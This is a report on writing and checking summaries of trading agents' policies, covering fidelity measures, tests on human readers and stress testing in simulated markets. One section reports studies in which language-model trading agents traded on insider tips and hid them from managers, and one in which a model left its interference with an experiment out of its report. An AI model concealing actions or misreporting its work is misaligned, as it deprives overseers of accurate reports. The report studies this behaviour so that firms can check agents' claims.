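Summarising in stages can also lose rare behaviour. At 30 words a decision, the log would contain three million words, so suppose the firm splits it into 50 parts of ten days each. The stressed day makes up 10% of its part, compared with 0.2% of the whole log, so the language model will probably mention it. But the other 49 partial summaries contain nothing about a withdrawal, so the model may drop it when merging them. The first request in SySLLM's prompt for the door-opening game is for "recurring patterns",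 and an event in only one of 50 parts is not recurring. The prompt also includes a request for notable inconsistencies between episodes, which might lead the model to keep the withdrawal. A firm should instruct the model to keep every behaviour mentioned in any part, along with its date and the number of times it occurred.

The last step favours typical drafts. If all the drafts that mention the withdrawal had one embedding and all the others had another, the average would lie nearer the larger group and the middle-ranked draft would come from it, so the choice would work like a majority vote. If each of ten drafts has a 30% chance of mentioning the withdrawal, there is a 97% chance that at least one does, but only about a 5% chance that six or more do. Real embeddings also reflect wording and length, so the effect would be less clear-cut.

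One advantage of a vote is that it also removes false claims that appear in only one or two drafts, but it can't distinguish them from true claims that few drafts mention. The firm can do that by collecting every claim from all ten drafts and checking the unusual ones against the log. For example, two rows confirm that the agent sells at market, whereas an invented claim would have no supporting rows.

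### A sentence that a reader can check

The firm's draft summary has one sentence on two-sided quoting and one on volatile markets. It needs a third, which should give the size of the sale as well as the trigger and the action:

> When the spread reaches five ticks, the agent cancels its quotes and sells its entire holding at market. This happened on one day in 500, when the agent sold 40 lots in two decisions.

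The risk controller can compare the 40 lots with the 20 waiting at the best bid that morning, and any reader can see from the number of days that the evidence is thin. The draft's sentence on volatile markets also needs a number, in this case a spread of two ticks.

Language models also readily produce sentences like "the agent manages its inventory prudently in adverse conditions". Such a sentence would cover the stressed day too, but readers could not predict an order from it or use a log to prove it wrong.

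### Turning the text back into rules

In Terra and colleagues' system, a user asks a question such as "when will you do this action?", and a language model translates it into a database query. An ordinary program does the rest. It retrieves the matching decisions, sorts every input into levels such as low, medium and high, and groups similar decisions together. Within each group, it keeps the most common combinations of levels until they cover 70% of the decisions. It then picks out the inputs that have the same level in all of these combinations and puts them into a template. Terra and colleagues tested the written explanations by turning them back into rules and using those rules to choose actions.

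The result is correct but stiff. One explanation of an agent that tilts phone antennas lists the levels of five inputs, gives the share of cases this condition accounts for (19.31%), and continues with "OR" and the next condition. With five levels per input, the explanations contained about 20 conditions on average. Terra and colleagues also had three language models write the explanations, but the models left out some of the information and presented the rest with flaws. These were fairly small open models, so stronger ones might do better.

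To test the text, the program finds the conditions that match a state and chooses the action the agent took most often under them. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one. Terra and colleagues then compared these choices with the agent's recorded actions and ran the rules in place of the agent.

When the task was to rock a car out of a valley, rules with five levels matched about 92% of the agent's actions and completed the task in some episodes. The rules performed poorly in pole balancing and moon landing. Terra and colleagues blame a few states in which the right action was essential. A stressed market poses the same danger. In the antenna simulation, the original agent earned a total reward of 11.08. Rules that matched 80% of its actions earned 10.10, while simpler rules that matched 70% earned 10.88. Bastani and colleagues had already proved that a closer match does not guarantee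 better performance.

The 70% cut-off deliberately removes rare cases. When Terra and colleagues kept all the cases, the average match with the agent's actions fell from 67% to 63%, and they concluded that the rare ones were most likely outliers. That may be right for the antennas, but for a market maker the cut-off could remove the only stressed day in two years.

The summary would still include the example agent's withdrawal, because the system can explain each action separately. If the risk controller asks when the agent sells at market, the program retrieves only two decisions, both with a spread of at least five ticks, and reports a very high spread. But suppose the agent also sold at market every evening to end the day without holdings. The evening sales would vastly outnumber the stressed ones, so if the program put them all in one group, the cut-off would remove the stressed cases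 and the controller would read only about the evening sales. The controller also has to think to ask about market sales, so the firm still needs a systematic search for omissions.

### Trading agents that report on themselves

A trading agent that is a language model can write its own account of its trading, and some already do. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a contest in which six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money in October 2025. With every order, a model had to supply a short justification, its confidence, a profit target, a stop (a price at which to cut its losses), and a condition that would invalidate the plan.

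On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin with borrowed money at 20x leverage. It justified the trade by citing strong momentum and a break above the recent price range, and set a target of $111,000 and a stop of $106,361. It kept to this plan through 443 further evaluations over almost 16 hours, until the price hit the target and the position closed automatically. A supervisor can check the size, target and stop against the orders, but not the justification, because the model could have bought for another reason and written the same words.

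Even honest justifications do not make a policy summary. Nof1 found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely bet on falling prices, while three of the other models did much more often. Each of Claude's reports could be accurate without revealing this tendency, which Nof1 found by comparing trades across models. The models were also highly sensitive to small changes in the prompt. In later contests, models given identical instructions still made very different decisions, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). A summary of a trading model must therefore name the exact model and prompt, and a firm that edits the prompt should assume the old summary is out of date.

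A harder problem is that the agent may misreport what it did. In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn put GPT-4 in charge of a simulated portfolio, with a prompt that did not tell it to lie. Shkolnikov (2026) recounts in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the model received an insider tip about a merger, traded on it, and then left the tip out of its report to its manager.

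Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, repeated the experiment with seven newer models, though none was among the strongest of 2026. The researchers varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless, applied different kinds of pressure, and compared single agents with teams of three. In a team, one agent gathered information, another proposed a strategy, and the third traded and reported to the manager. Another language model judged the results.

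| Outcome | Single agents | Teams of three |
|---|---:|---:|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among those that traded on it | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when the manager asked, among those that had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

About a third of the single agents' reports were deceptive across all runs, but the share rose to nine in ten among runs with an illegal trade, when a compliance officer would most need an accurate report. Asking again hardly reduced the deception. When the scenario threatened the organisation's survival, teams kept up the deception in 87% of runs, compared with 36% for single agents. This matters for a firm that hopes to make its agents safer by dividing the work among them.

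Stronger models do not all behave this way. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations outside trading. In one, models often objected to an experiment and interfered with it. Most of those that interfered told their team. One model often left its interference out of its report, and in the run the paper describes most fully, it admitted what it had done only when a manager asked precise questions about the changes. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so their results show that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

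Training can reduce the problem. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, and the share of team runs with persistent deception fell from 62% to 30%. They then trained each model, on its own answers, to match the word choices of a small model already trained for honesty, and the share fell to 15%. However, a model penalised for admitting shortcuts in its written reasoning may learn to hide the shortcuts rather than stop taking them.

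Shkolnikov questions whether experiments like these reveal an intention to deceive. The model may be continuing a story set up by the prompt, or it may have favoured the true answer but picked a false one by chance. In Shkolnikov's own version of the trading scenario, two 2026 models leaned 33 and 13 percentage points more towards hiding the tip when their manager did not already know about it. The effect almost disappeared for one of them when the question was phrased negatively. Explicitly supplying the tactic of hiding the source made concealment far more likely than supplying only a motive.

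The false report matters more to a supervisor than the origin of the deception, and Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do harm whatever its cause. In another of Shkolnikov's results, which bears more directly on policy summaries, a model made a choice at random and then gave reasons that fitted the choice but could not have caused it. An agent's explanation of its trade may likewise be a plausible story composed afterwards, even if the agent has nothing to hide. The firm should therefore base the summary on the order log and use the agent's own reports only as claims to check. If the example agent were a language model, it might attribute its sales to prudence, momentum or a forecast, but the log would still show 40 lots sold at market in two decisions.

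## Measuring how well the summary matches the policy

Checking the log can establish whether each claim in a summary is true, but readers also need to know how far to trust the summary as a whole. The usual measure is fidelity, which is how closely the summary's predictions match what the policy does in a named set of situations. The score depends heavily on how the firm counts, and the draft summary of the example agent scores 99.8% by one method and 53.7% by another. Most research on these measures used games and simulated robots, though one study used a simulated broker.

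### Counting correct predictions

The simplest method counts the decisions in which the summary and the policy give the same action. *ReShap* (2026), which derives readable policies from agents that play video games, defines fidelity this way:

$$F=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\}$$

Here $S$ is the set of states in the test, $\pi(s)$ is the agent's action, and $\hat\pi(s)$ is the action a reader would expect from the summary. The term inside the sum is 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they differ.

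A reader who follows the draft summary correctly predicts 99.8% of the example agent's 100,000 decisions. But a summary that said only "the agent always quotes on both sides" would score 98%. When nearly the whole log comes from calm markets, any summary that describes them correctly gets a high score.

The draft can even score 100%. If the firm tests it on 1,000 decisions drawn at random from the log, there is about a 13% chance that none comes from the stressed day. The firm could also argue that the draft does not cover stressed markets and leave those decisions out of $S$. Terra and colleagues guard against this by reporting the share of recorded states that match none of their rules. In the moon-landing task, that share was 28% when they divided each input at its median and 7% when a small decision tree chose the dividing points. For the draft, it is fairer to count the stressed decisions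 as errors, because most readers will assume that the rule for volatile markets still applies.

### Scoring by market, by action and by cost

The draft scores 100% in calm markets, 100% in volatile ones and 0% in stressed ones. These separate scores are more useful than their unweighted average of 66.7%, because the average depends on how the firm divides the market. If the firm put volatile and stressed decisions into one "unsettled" group, the draft would score 90% there and 95% on average.

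A summary can score well in stressed markets and still omit a brief but important action. Suppose a second summary correctly reports that the agent withdraws in stressed markets but not that it first sells its holdings. The sales use up the best bid, but they take only two of that day's 200 decisions, and the agent then waits with no orders, so the summary scores 99% in stressed markets. The firm can catch the omission by also scoring each type of action, because the summary predicts neither of the two sales at market. When Terra and colleagues tested rules for an agent that rocks a car out of a valley, their simplest rules matched 88% of its actions, but only 63% when every type of action counted equally.

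A third option is to weight each decision by what a wrong action would cost:

$$F_w=\frac{\sum_{s\in S} w(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi(s)\}}{\sum_{s\in S} w(s)}$$

The draft scores 53.7% because the stressed day accounts for €100,000 of the €216,000 at stake in the log. The sentence about always quoting on both sides scores 45.4%. The second summary scores 99.5% despite its omission, because the weights reflect only the agent's own losses.

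### Why equal profit does not show equal behaviour

The firm can also turn the summary into a trading program and compare its profit with the agent's. Suppose the example agent earns €2,000 a day, or €1 million over the 500 days. A program that followed the draft would lose €100,000 of that on the stressed day, leaving it with 90% of the agent's profit. In a 250-day test with no stressed day, it would earn the same amount as the agent.

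Even on the full log, programs with the same profit can behave very differently. A program that is wrong in all 1,800 volatile decisions earns €18,000 less than the agent, and so does one that is wrong in 18,000 calm decisions. Both keep 98.2% of the agent's profit, but the first misrepresents how the agent handles volatility and the second is wrong in almost a fifth of calm decisions. Profit can also depend on luck. If prices had recovered quickly on the stressed day, a program that kept offering its lots for sale might have earned more than the agent, which sold at once.

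Bastani and colleagues proved that high fidelity does not guarantee equal performance either. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) tested simple surrogates of networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched a network's output closely but lost the extra accuracy that made the network better than simpler models. In several cases, they predicted the real data worse than a linear model trained directly on it. Many trading firms use networks to predict prices, and a small gain in accuracy may be their only reason for doing so.

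The measures suit different readers:

| Measure | Draft's score | Question it helps answer |
|---|---:|---|
| Share of all decisions | 99.8% | Trader: how often will the agent surprise me in ordinary trading? |
| Share by market (calm, volatile, stressed) | 100%, 100%, 0% | Trader and compliance officer: can I rely on the summary in this market? |
| Sales at market predicted | 0 of 2 | Regulator: does the account include the actions that move other people's prices? |
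| Share weighted by cost | 53.7% | Risk controller: how much money depends on the decisions it gets wrong? |
| Share of the agent's profit | 90% | Developer: could we trade with the simple rules instead? |

### Testing clips and prose on readers

Clips and prose do not give an action for every state, so a person has to use them to predict what the policy will do. SySLLM's scores did not test such predictions, because they compared its summaries with what experts had written. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) complain in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that researchers who do consult people often ask only how well they feel they understood. They recommend tasks with right answers, such as predicting the agent's next action, identifying its goal, or finding a change in the state that would make it act differently.

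Questions about the next action are easy to mark but may be easy to guess. If the model has many possible actions, the question needs a shortlist of them, and the summary must not contain the answer to the exact question. Questions about changes in the state suit a risk controller better. One for the example agent could be "The spread is two ticks. How wide must it get before the agent withdraws?" The answer is five, but a reader can't work that out from the draft.

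To measure what the summary contributes, the firm should ask readers the same questions before and after they see it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a two-phase test of this kind with both people and language models. Suppose readers initially assume that the example agent always quotes on both sides. On questions drawn at random from the log, they score 98% before reading the draft summary and 99.8% afterwards. The summary's contribution is far clearer if a third of the questions come from each kind of market. Readers then score 33.3% before and 66.7% afterwards, and would score 100% if the sentence about withdrawal were added.

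Testing readers before and after they read the draft summary can also show whether it misleads them. If 40% of readers correctly predict beforehand that the agent withdraws under stress, and none do afterwards, the draft has left them worse prepared for the day when losses are largest.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, found that written explanations of single decisions helped people predict an agent's next actions, but participants struggled to identify invented facts in the text. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested explanations that included uncertain as well as certain conditions. Users answered more questions correctly with these than with a simpler baseline, and took no longer. This result is mildly encouraging for summaries that include caveats, such as that the rule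 for stressed markets is based on one day of data.

### How readers generalise from examples

*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* compares two ways people generalise from examples to other states. Some readers imitate, looking for the most similar example and expecting the same action. Others infer the agent's goal and work out how it would pursue that goal.

The researchers wrote two programs, one to represent each type of reader, and chose sets of examples to suit one program or the other. On the questions later used with people, the programs predicted 67% to 100% of actions correctly when the examples were chosen for their own method, and 11% to 33% when the examples were chosen for the other program's method.

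They then tested 147 people online, who predicted nine actions each. In one task a program chose drugs for simulated HIV patients, and in the other an agent crossed a grid of coloured squares. In the drug task, 78% of participants described matching similar cases. Participants got 45% right with examples chosen for imitators and 33% with the other examples, compared with 25% for guessing. In the grid task, the choice of examples made no real difference (38% and 37%), but participants who described inferring a goal got 66% right, while those who described imitating got 27%.

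A score from such a test therefore depends on the readers as well as the summary. Suppose a reader has watched clips of the example agent quoting on one side at a spread of two ticks and selling at market at five. If they predict by imitation, they will choose the closer clip when asked about four ticks and wrongly predict a sale, since the agent does not withdraw until five. Someone who reasons from the agent's goals may answer correctly at four ticks. But if they have read only the draft, they may expect the agent to keep its offers in the book at five as well, because selling at market costs more when the spread is wide. The firm should recruit its test readers from the trading, risk and compliance staff who will use the summary.

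Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught 39 people how two simulated robots behave and asked them to draw the robots' routes in new settings. Those who reasoned about rewards and costs generally did best, although the other groups had only one to four members each. Narayan scored each route as right or wrong and also measured its regret, which is how much less reward it earned than the robot's own route. Like weighting by cost, regret distinguishes small errors from large ones.

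Narayan found no statistically significant support for the main hypothesis, that people would learn better by correcting wrong routes. But the study also tested people again 24 to 36 hours later, and a trading firm should do the same. A trader who sees the quotes vanish has to remember the summary, and a test taken with the text in view does not measure recall.

### Situations that mislead almost everyone

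In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) asked 124 people without AI training to predict an agent's moves in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice. One group got no explanation. The others saw maps of the inputs that mattered most, bars showing the expected rewards of each type, or both. These explained single decisions, so participants had to infer the whole policy from them.

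At the end, people who had seen both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who had seen none, but their predictions were less consistent. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. Some participants tried to take everything into account, while those without explanations used a simpler rule that happened to be right. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), an earlier account of the experiment, adds that the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. A risk controller with a few minutes for each agent would probably have the same trouble.

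In some situations, no group did better than guessing. The agent ignored tanks unless it had nothing else to attack. When an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, many because they expected the agent to remove the threat. At four other decisions, at least three-quarters of participants given no explanation predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues warn that averaging over such different situations would have cancelled out the effects.

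A market maker that leaves a falling market may be just as counterintuitive to a reader who thinks its job is to supply quotes. The questions about stressed markets therefore need their own score, even if there are only a few.

### Language models as test readers

Firms that retrain their agents every month cannot easily gather a panel of staff each time, so they may want a language model to take the test instead. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025), a model reads a description of a driving scenario and an explanation, then picks the vehicle's goal and next manoeuvre, each from four options. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares a model trained with explanations to one trained without them.

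Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 different kinds of information about an agent in a search-and-rescue game. The hardest questions were about states where two strategies would lead to different next moves. For an agent that explored before clearing rubble, the model predicted 90% of these moves correctly from rules in a decision tree, 5% from samples of recorded behaviour, and 30% with neither. The samples were small, but the recorded behaviour evidently made the model's predictions worse here.

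*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures how much an explanation improves a model's predictions of another model's answers, and reports that more fluent wording did not necessarily help. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns of a more basic problem, that a language model may predict the answer without using the explanation. For example, a model may have learned in training that market makers often withdraw under stress. It could then answer correctly about the example agent even though the draft implies the opposite, and the firm would wrongly credit the draft. To check for this, the firm can give the model a deliberately false summary and see whether its answers change.

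### A broker whose best policy is known

Mathematicians have worked out the best policy exactly for a few simplified markets. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) trained agents in one of them. A broker takes orders from an informed trader, who has private information about the price, and from uninformed clients. The broker trades in the open market to control the resulting inventory. Trading quickly is expensive, but trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price moves. The best trading rate is a weighted sum of five quantities: the broker's inventory, the informed trader's inventory, the price impact of past trades, the private signal and the uninformed order flow. The weights change over the trading period.

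The agents learned through Proximal Policy Optimization, the method that produced the clean boundaries at Hudson River Trading, and could choose rates from −100 to 100. Without uninformed orders, the better type of network typically missed the best rate by about 5.5. With those orders, it typically missed by 20.4, and its average payoff was −7.06, compared with 0.13 for the solution. The network was capable of better, since the same design came within about 2 of the best rate when Wong and Campajola trained it directly on the correct actions in the simpler market.

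This is a useful setting for testing summaries, though Wong and Campajola did not write any. Someone summarising the trained broker may instead describe what a good broker does, which would fit the solution but not the agent. The firm can detect this by scoring the summary against both. If the solution is the closer match, the writer has probably made this mistake. Language models may be prone to it, since *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) found that their beliefs about optimal behaviour may influence their predictions of what an agent does.

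The broker's market also has an unusually close link between profit and behaviour. Ignoring the limits on the trading rate, the expected shortfall against the solution is

$$J^{*}-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_k c_k\,(v_k-v_k^{*})^2$$

where $v_k$ is the agent's trading rate at step $k$, $v_k^{*}$ is the best rate in the same state, and $c_k$ is a positive weight. An agent with no expected shortfall must therefore trade like the solution in the states it reaches. This works because each state has a single best action. Two imperfect agents can still have the same shortfall for different reasons, for example if one makes small errors all day and the other makes large errors for a few minutes.

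The error also depended on the choice of test states. A network with memory, trained directly on the correct actions, was off by about 2.6 in states from the solution's own runs. When it controlled the simulator and reached its own states, the error was at least 12 in all five training runs and far larger in the worst one. This looks like the compounding of errors that DAgger is meant to reduce.

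Another of Wong and Campajola's results casts doubt on cost weights that come from the agent's own value estimates. With uninformed orders in the market, the agents' value estimates could distinguish better states from worse ones. But for two nearby trading rates in the same state, the estimates ranked the better one higher in only 51.7% of 120 comparisons, about what chance would give. The gap between the best and worst actions may be easier to estimate, because those actions are further apart. Even so, a firm should check its weights by simulating what the alternative actions would have cost.

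Wong and Campajola also found a learned policy that is easy to summarise. They halved the cost of trading, kept the old formula and trained an agent to add a correction. The largest correction in the test runs was 1.41, so "the old formula, plus or minus 1.41" describes the policy and gives the maximum error of that summary in those runs. However, the agent had not learned much, as its correction closed only 2.2% of the gap between the old formula and the best policy for the new cost.

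### Reporting a fidelity figure

Whenever a firm reports a fidelity figure, it should also report the set of situations the figure covers, the sample size and the score in the worst condition. For a reader test, the sample size includes the number of readers and the number of questions.

The sample size should also reflect how many separate events the decisions come from. Suppose the firm adds the missing sentence to the draft and the new version predicts all 200 stressed decisions correctly. If those decisions were independent, the firm could be 95% confident that the summary is right in at least 98.5% of such decisions. But they all come from one day, and if that day is treated as a single trial, the lower limit is only 5% with the same confidence.

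For the draft summary, the full report could read:

> The summary correctly predicted 99.8% of the policy's 100,000 decisions over 500 days. Always predicting two-sided quotes would score 98%. The summary did worst when spreads were five ticks or more, where it predicted none of the 200 decisions correctly. All 200 came from one day.

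## Testing the summary under market stress

With the missing sentence added, the firm's summary predicts every decision on the example agent's stressed day, but one day is weak evidence that it will do so on others. To test the summary further, the firm has to run the agent in stressed markets that its log does not contain. It can replay old crises, simulate other traders, generate artificial order books or have a program search for damaging scenarios. Researchers have built tools of each kind for trading, mainly to train agents or test how profitable they are. Most studies of whether explanations remain reliable when conditions change come from other fields, such as fraud detection and house prices.

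### Why fidelity falls when conditions change

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity in a way that allows a surrogate to be tested on different inputs from those used to fit it. A change in the mix of inputs is called a distribution shift. Fitting makes a surrogate accurate in the situations that are common in the log, but it doesn't correct the surrogate's errors elsewhere.

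*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a small example of how a summary can score perfectly and later fail. A model bases its decisions on one input, and a second input has always risen and fallen with it. A summary that names the second input by mistake predicts every decision correctly until the two inputs stop moving together.

An order book's spread and depth can form such a pair, because books tend to thin out as spreads widen. Suppose the best bid held fewer than 30 lots throughout the example agent's stressed day and more than 30 on every other day. The firm could then write "when fewer than 30 lots wait at the best bid, the agent withdraws and sells", and its summary would score 100% on the log even though the agent reacts to the spread. If the spread later reaches five ticks while 100 lots wait at the best bid, readers will expect one-sided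 quotes, but the agent will sell. The firm can catch this mistake by testing the policy on invented states with a wide spread and a deep book.

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured losses of this kind on records of bail defendants, school students and hospital patients. They fitted explanations of a neural network to one group, such as defendants in one state, and tested them on another. Rule summaries made with an existing method lost 21% to 23% of their fidelity, which fell from 0.75 to 0.59 on the bail data.

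The paper's own method chooses the summary that does best under the worst of many small changes to the inputs. A single set of rules made this way lost only 3% to 5% of its fidelity, but on the bail data its fidelity started lower, at 0.64. Fitting separate rules to each cluster of similar cases removed that disadvantage. However, the method protects against small changes in a few inputs, and a stressed market makes large changes to most of a trading agent's inputs at once.

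A summary can lose fidelity at one extreme of the data but not at the other. Using only the middle 80% of homes by income, Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts Californian house prices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the surrogate scored about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth. A trading firm could be misled if it tested its summary in a sudden rally and assumed the result also held for a sudden fall.

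### Three causes of a wrong prediction

When a summary leads its reader to a wrong prediction under market stress, the firm needs to know the cause, because different causes need different remedies.

The simplest cause is that the summary wrongly describes a policy that behaves consistently, as with the firm's draft. The firm then only has to rewrite the sentence. Some policies do behave consistently in unfamiliar markets. In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), agents trained in a volatile simulated market kept a very similar selling schedule in a market with almost no volatility, and vice versa. One sentence could describe that schedule in both markets.

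A summary can be accurate and still lead the reader to expect too much profit. *When Valid Signals Fail* (2026) describes a trading policy that used signals extracted by a language model. The signals predicted returns well overall, but the policy could not exploit them after a macroeconomic shock in the first half of 2025. "Buys when the signal is strong" might have remained true in those months, but a risk controller would have wanted to know that the trades had stopped making money.

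A second possibility is that the policy has no consistent behaviour to describe. A neural network produces an action for any input, and when the input is unlike anything in its training, the action may depend on accidents of training. Suppose a retrained version of the example agent meets 100 stressed states that differ by only one or two lots in the book, and it withdraws in 55 and quotes on one side in 45. No rule that treats these states alike can predict more than 55% of the decisions. The firm can detect the problem by making small changes to the inputs and comparing several copies of the agent trained from different random starting points. The summary should then include a warning that the agent is unpredictable above a certain spread, and the firm should probably use a hard-coded rule there.

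Finally, a reader may misjudge the whole day even if the summary is right about every decision, because the market reacts to the agent. On the example agent's stressed day, the spread widened from five ticks to eight as the agent sold. Other traders' programs react too. In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026), simulated market makers withdraw one after another as volatility rises, which widens spreads and thins the order book. Their withdrawal is the main amplifier of the crash.

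If another firm's agent withdraws at a spread of four ticks and this widens the spread to five, the example agent withdraws too, turning a volatile day into a stressed one. As more firms use similar agents, stressed days could become more common than one in 500 even if the example agent's policy never changes. Rewording the summary cannot solve this problem, so the firm has to test the agent in a market that responds to its actions.

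### Why past data cannot settle the question

Suppose the firm wants to be 95% confident that its summary is right on at least 95% of stressed days. If the summary were right on exactly 95% of them, the probability of $n$ independent stressed days in a row without a miss would be $0.95^n$. The firm needs enough days to bring that probability down to 5%:

$$0.95^{n}\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4$$

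It therefore needs 59 stressed days without a miss. If one trading day in 500 is stressed, that takes 29,500 trading days on average, or about 118 years. A single miss raises the requirement to 93 stressed days, which take about 186 years. Weaker claims take less time to test, but still more than a firm has.

| Claim, at 95% confidence: the summary is right on at least | Stressed days needed without a miss | Trading days | Years |
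|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% of stressed days | 5 | 2,500 | 10 |
| 80% | 14 | 7,000 | 28 |
| 90% | 29 | 14,500 | 58 |
| 95% | 59 | 29,500 | 118 |
| 99% | 299 | 149,500 | 598 |

If the firm retrains the agent every month, each version has only about a 4% chance of meeting even one stressed day.

Running the agent on 59 instruments at once would not help much, because the results would not be independent. *Get Real* (2019), a paper on judging the realism of market simulators, notes that assets' extreme price moves in a financial crisis can be very highly correlated even when their average returns are not.

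### Why the annual capacity test does not help

Firms covered by RTS 6 already run a yearly stress test, but it mainly concerns capacity. They must test whether their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. An agent that processed every message on time would pass, even if it then sold its holdings into an almost empty order book.

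The example agent might not change its behaviour during such a test, because doubling the traffic of a calm market makes it busier but can leave the spread at one tick throughout. To meet its separate duty on stressed markets under RTS 6, a firm has to test what the agent does as well as how fast its systems run.

### Replaying old crises

The easiest test is to run the current agent on real prices and orders recorded during a past crisis, even one that happened years before the agent was trained. The firm can then compare the agent's actions with the summary's predictions in those stressed states.

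The same crisis can affect instruments very differently. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) compares market data from before and during the COVID-19 shock of 2020. Apple's shares had many more trades, wider spreads and higher volatility during the shock. For Twilio, a software company, the number and size of trades stayed broadly similar, and the clearest change was in the spread. Testing a summary on Twilio's data alone would therefore cover wide spreads but not a surge in trading.

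Hafsi and Vittori explain in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning in a Multi-Agent Market Simulator* (2024) that a replay captures only the temporary effect of a trade, because the recorded traders cannot react and the price has to return to its recorded path. When the example agent sells 20 lots and uses up the best bid, the next record shows the bid as if nobody had sold. The agent's second sale then gets a better price than it would in reality, and the spread may never widen from five ticks to six. A replay is therefore best suited to finding a badly worded rule or an erratic policy.

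### Simulating other traders

In a simulator with many traders, the market can respond to the agent. *ABIDES* (2019) describes an open-source simulator in which different types of program trade on an artificial exchange, with delays for computing and network traffic. Hafsi and Vittori used its reference set-up to train an execution agent. The agent shared the market with 1,000 noise traders, which place random orders; 102 value traders, which trade on an estimate of the asset's value; 12 momentum traders, which follow recent price trends; and market makers, which updated their quotes every second. When a large order uses up the best quotes, the other programs adjust, and the price moves as a result of their behaviour rather than by a fixed formula.

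But the designers have to decide what a crisis looks like. In this set-up, major news makes the asset's underlying value jump by an amount drawn from a distribution they choose in advance. They also choose how the market makers respond. If the market makers keep quoting however far the price falls, the example agent will find buyers for its 40 lots, but in a real crisis there might be none.

Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026), in *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, rely more on data. They reduce the order book to its spread and the imbalance between buying and selling volume, and estimate from market records how it moves from one state to the next. They then add a feedback effect, which fades over time, of recent trades on the price. In the simulator, as in real markets, each further lot of a large order moves the price less than the one before, and the price partly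 recovers afterwards. The simulator is designed for large-tick assets, whose spread is usually one tick, so it will have little data on spreads of five ticks, where the example agent's behaviour changes.

*JAX-LOB* (Frey, Sapora and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator whose main attraction is speed, as it processes thousands of order books in parallel on a graphics processor. *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025) uses similar hardware to train many trading agents together. With tools like these, a firm could produce 59 stressed days, or 299, without waiting for a crisis. But the 95% confidence would then apply to simulated stressed days, and to real ones only if the simulator is realistic.

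### Generating order books

Researchers can train a model on market data to generate new order books instead of programming individual traders. Wang, Bacalum and colleagues (2026), in *FlowLOB*, point out that each instrument has only one history, so nobody can observe how the same day would have gone with higher volatility or a thinner book. Their model, trained on eight Hong Kong stocks, lets the user set the trend, volatility, depth and imbalance of the book it generates. In 42 of 48 tests, changing a setting moved the generated data towards the corresponding extreme in real data.

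This control lets a firm request thin, volatile books and see where the summary starts to fail. But the extremes came from data for the last four months of 2025, so "high volatility" means high for those months, which may be mild compared with a crisis. The model also generates snapshots of the book instead of individual orders, so it is hard to work out how other traders would have responded to the agent's sales.

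Other models generate the orders themselves. *LOB-Bench* (Nagy, Frey et al., 2025) tested five of them on Alphabet and Intel shares. One model reproduced especially well how prices typically respond to different kinds of order, which a firm needs in order to test the effect of its agent's sales. However, the generated data drifted further from real data the longer a model ran. Each generated order becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors build up, as they do when a simple copy of a policy acts alone. A firm that tests its agent over a whole stressed day could therefore be using a market that is extreme only because of these errors.

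### How realistic simulated crises are

Researchers usually judge a market simulator by whether it reproduces stylised facts, statistical patterns found in many real markets. For example, extreme price moves are more common than a bell curve predicts, and volatile periods tend to cluster. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (Ishbulatov, 2026) reports that simulated traders that act at random within a budget can make a market efficient but do not reproduce these two patterns. A test of the summary in such a market would include too few extreme moves.

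Reproducing the patterns is not enough either. *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022) warns that many different simulators can produce the same stylised facts, as can different settings of a single simulator. Two simulators might therefore give similar results for ordinary days but different results for a crisis. Suppose that after the example agent's sales the spread narrows to two ticks in one simulator and widens to nine in the other. The firm can't tell from the stylised facts which is right, so it should run both and report the worse result.

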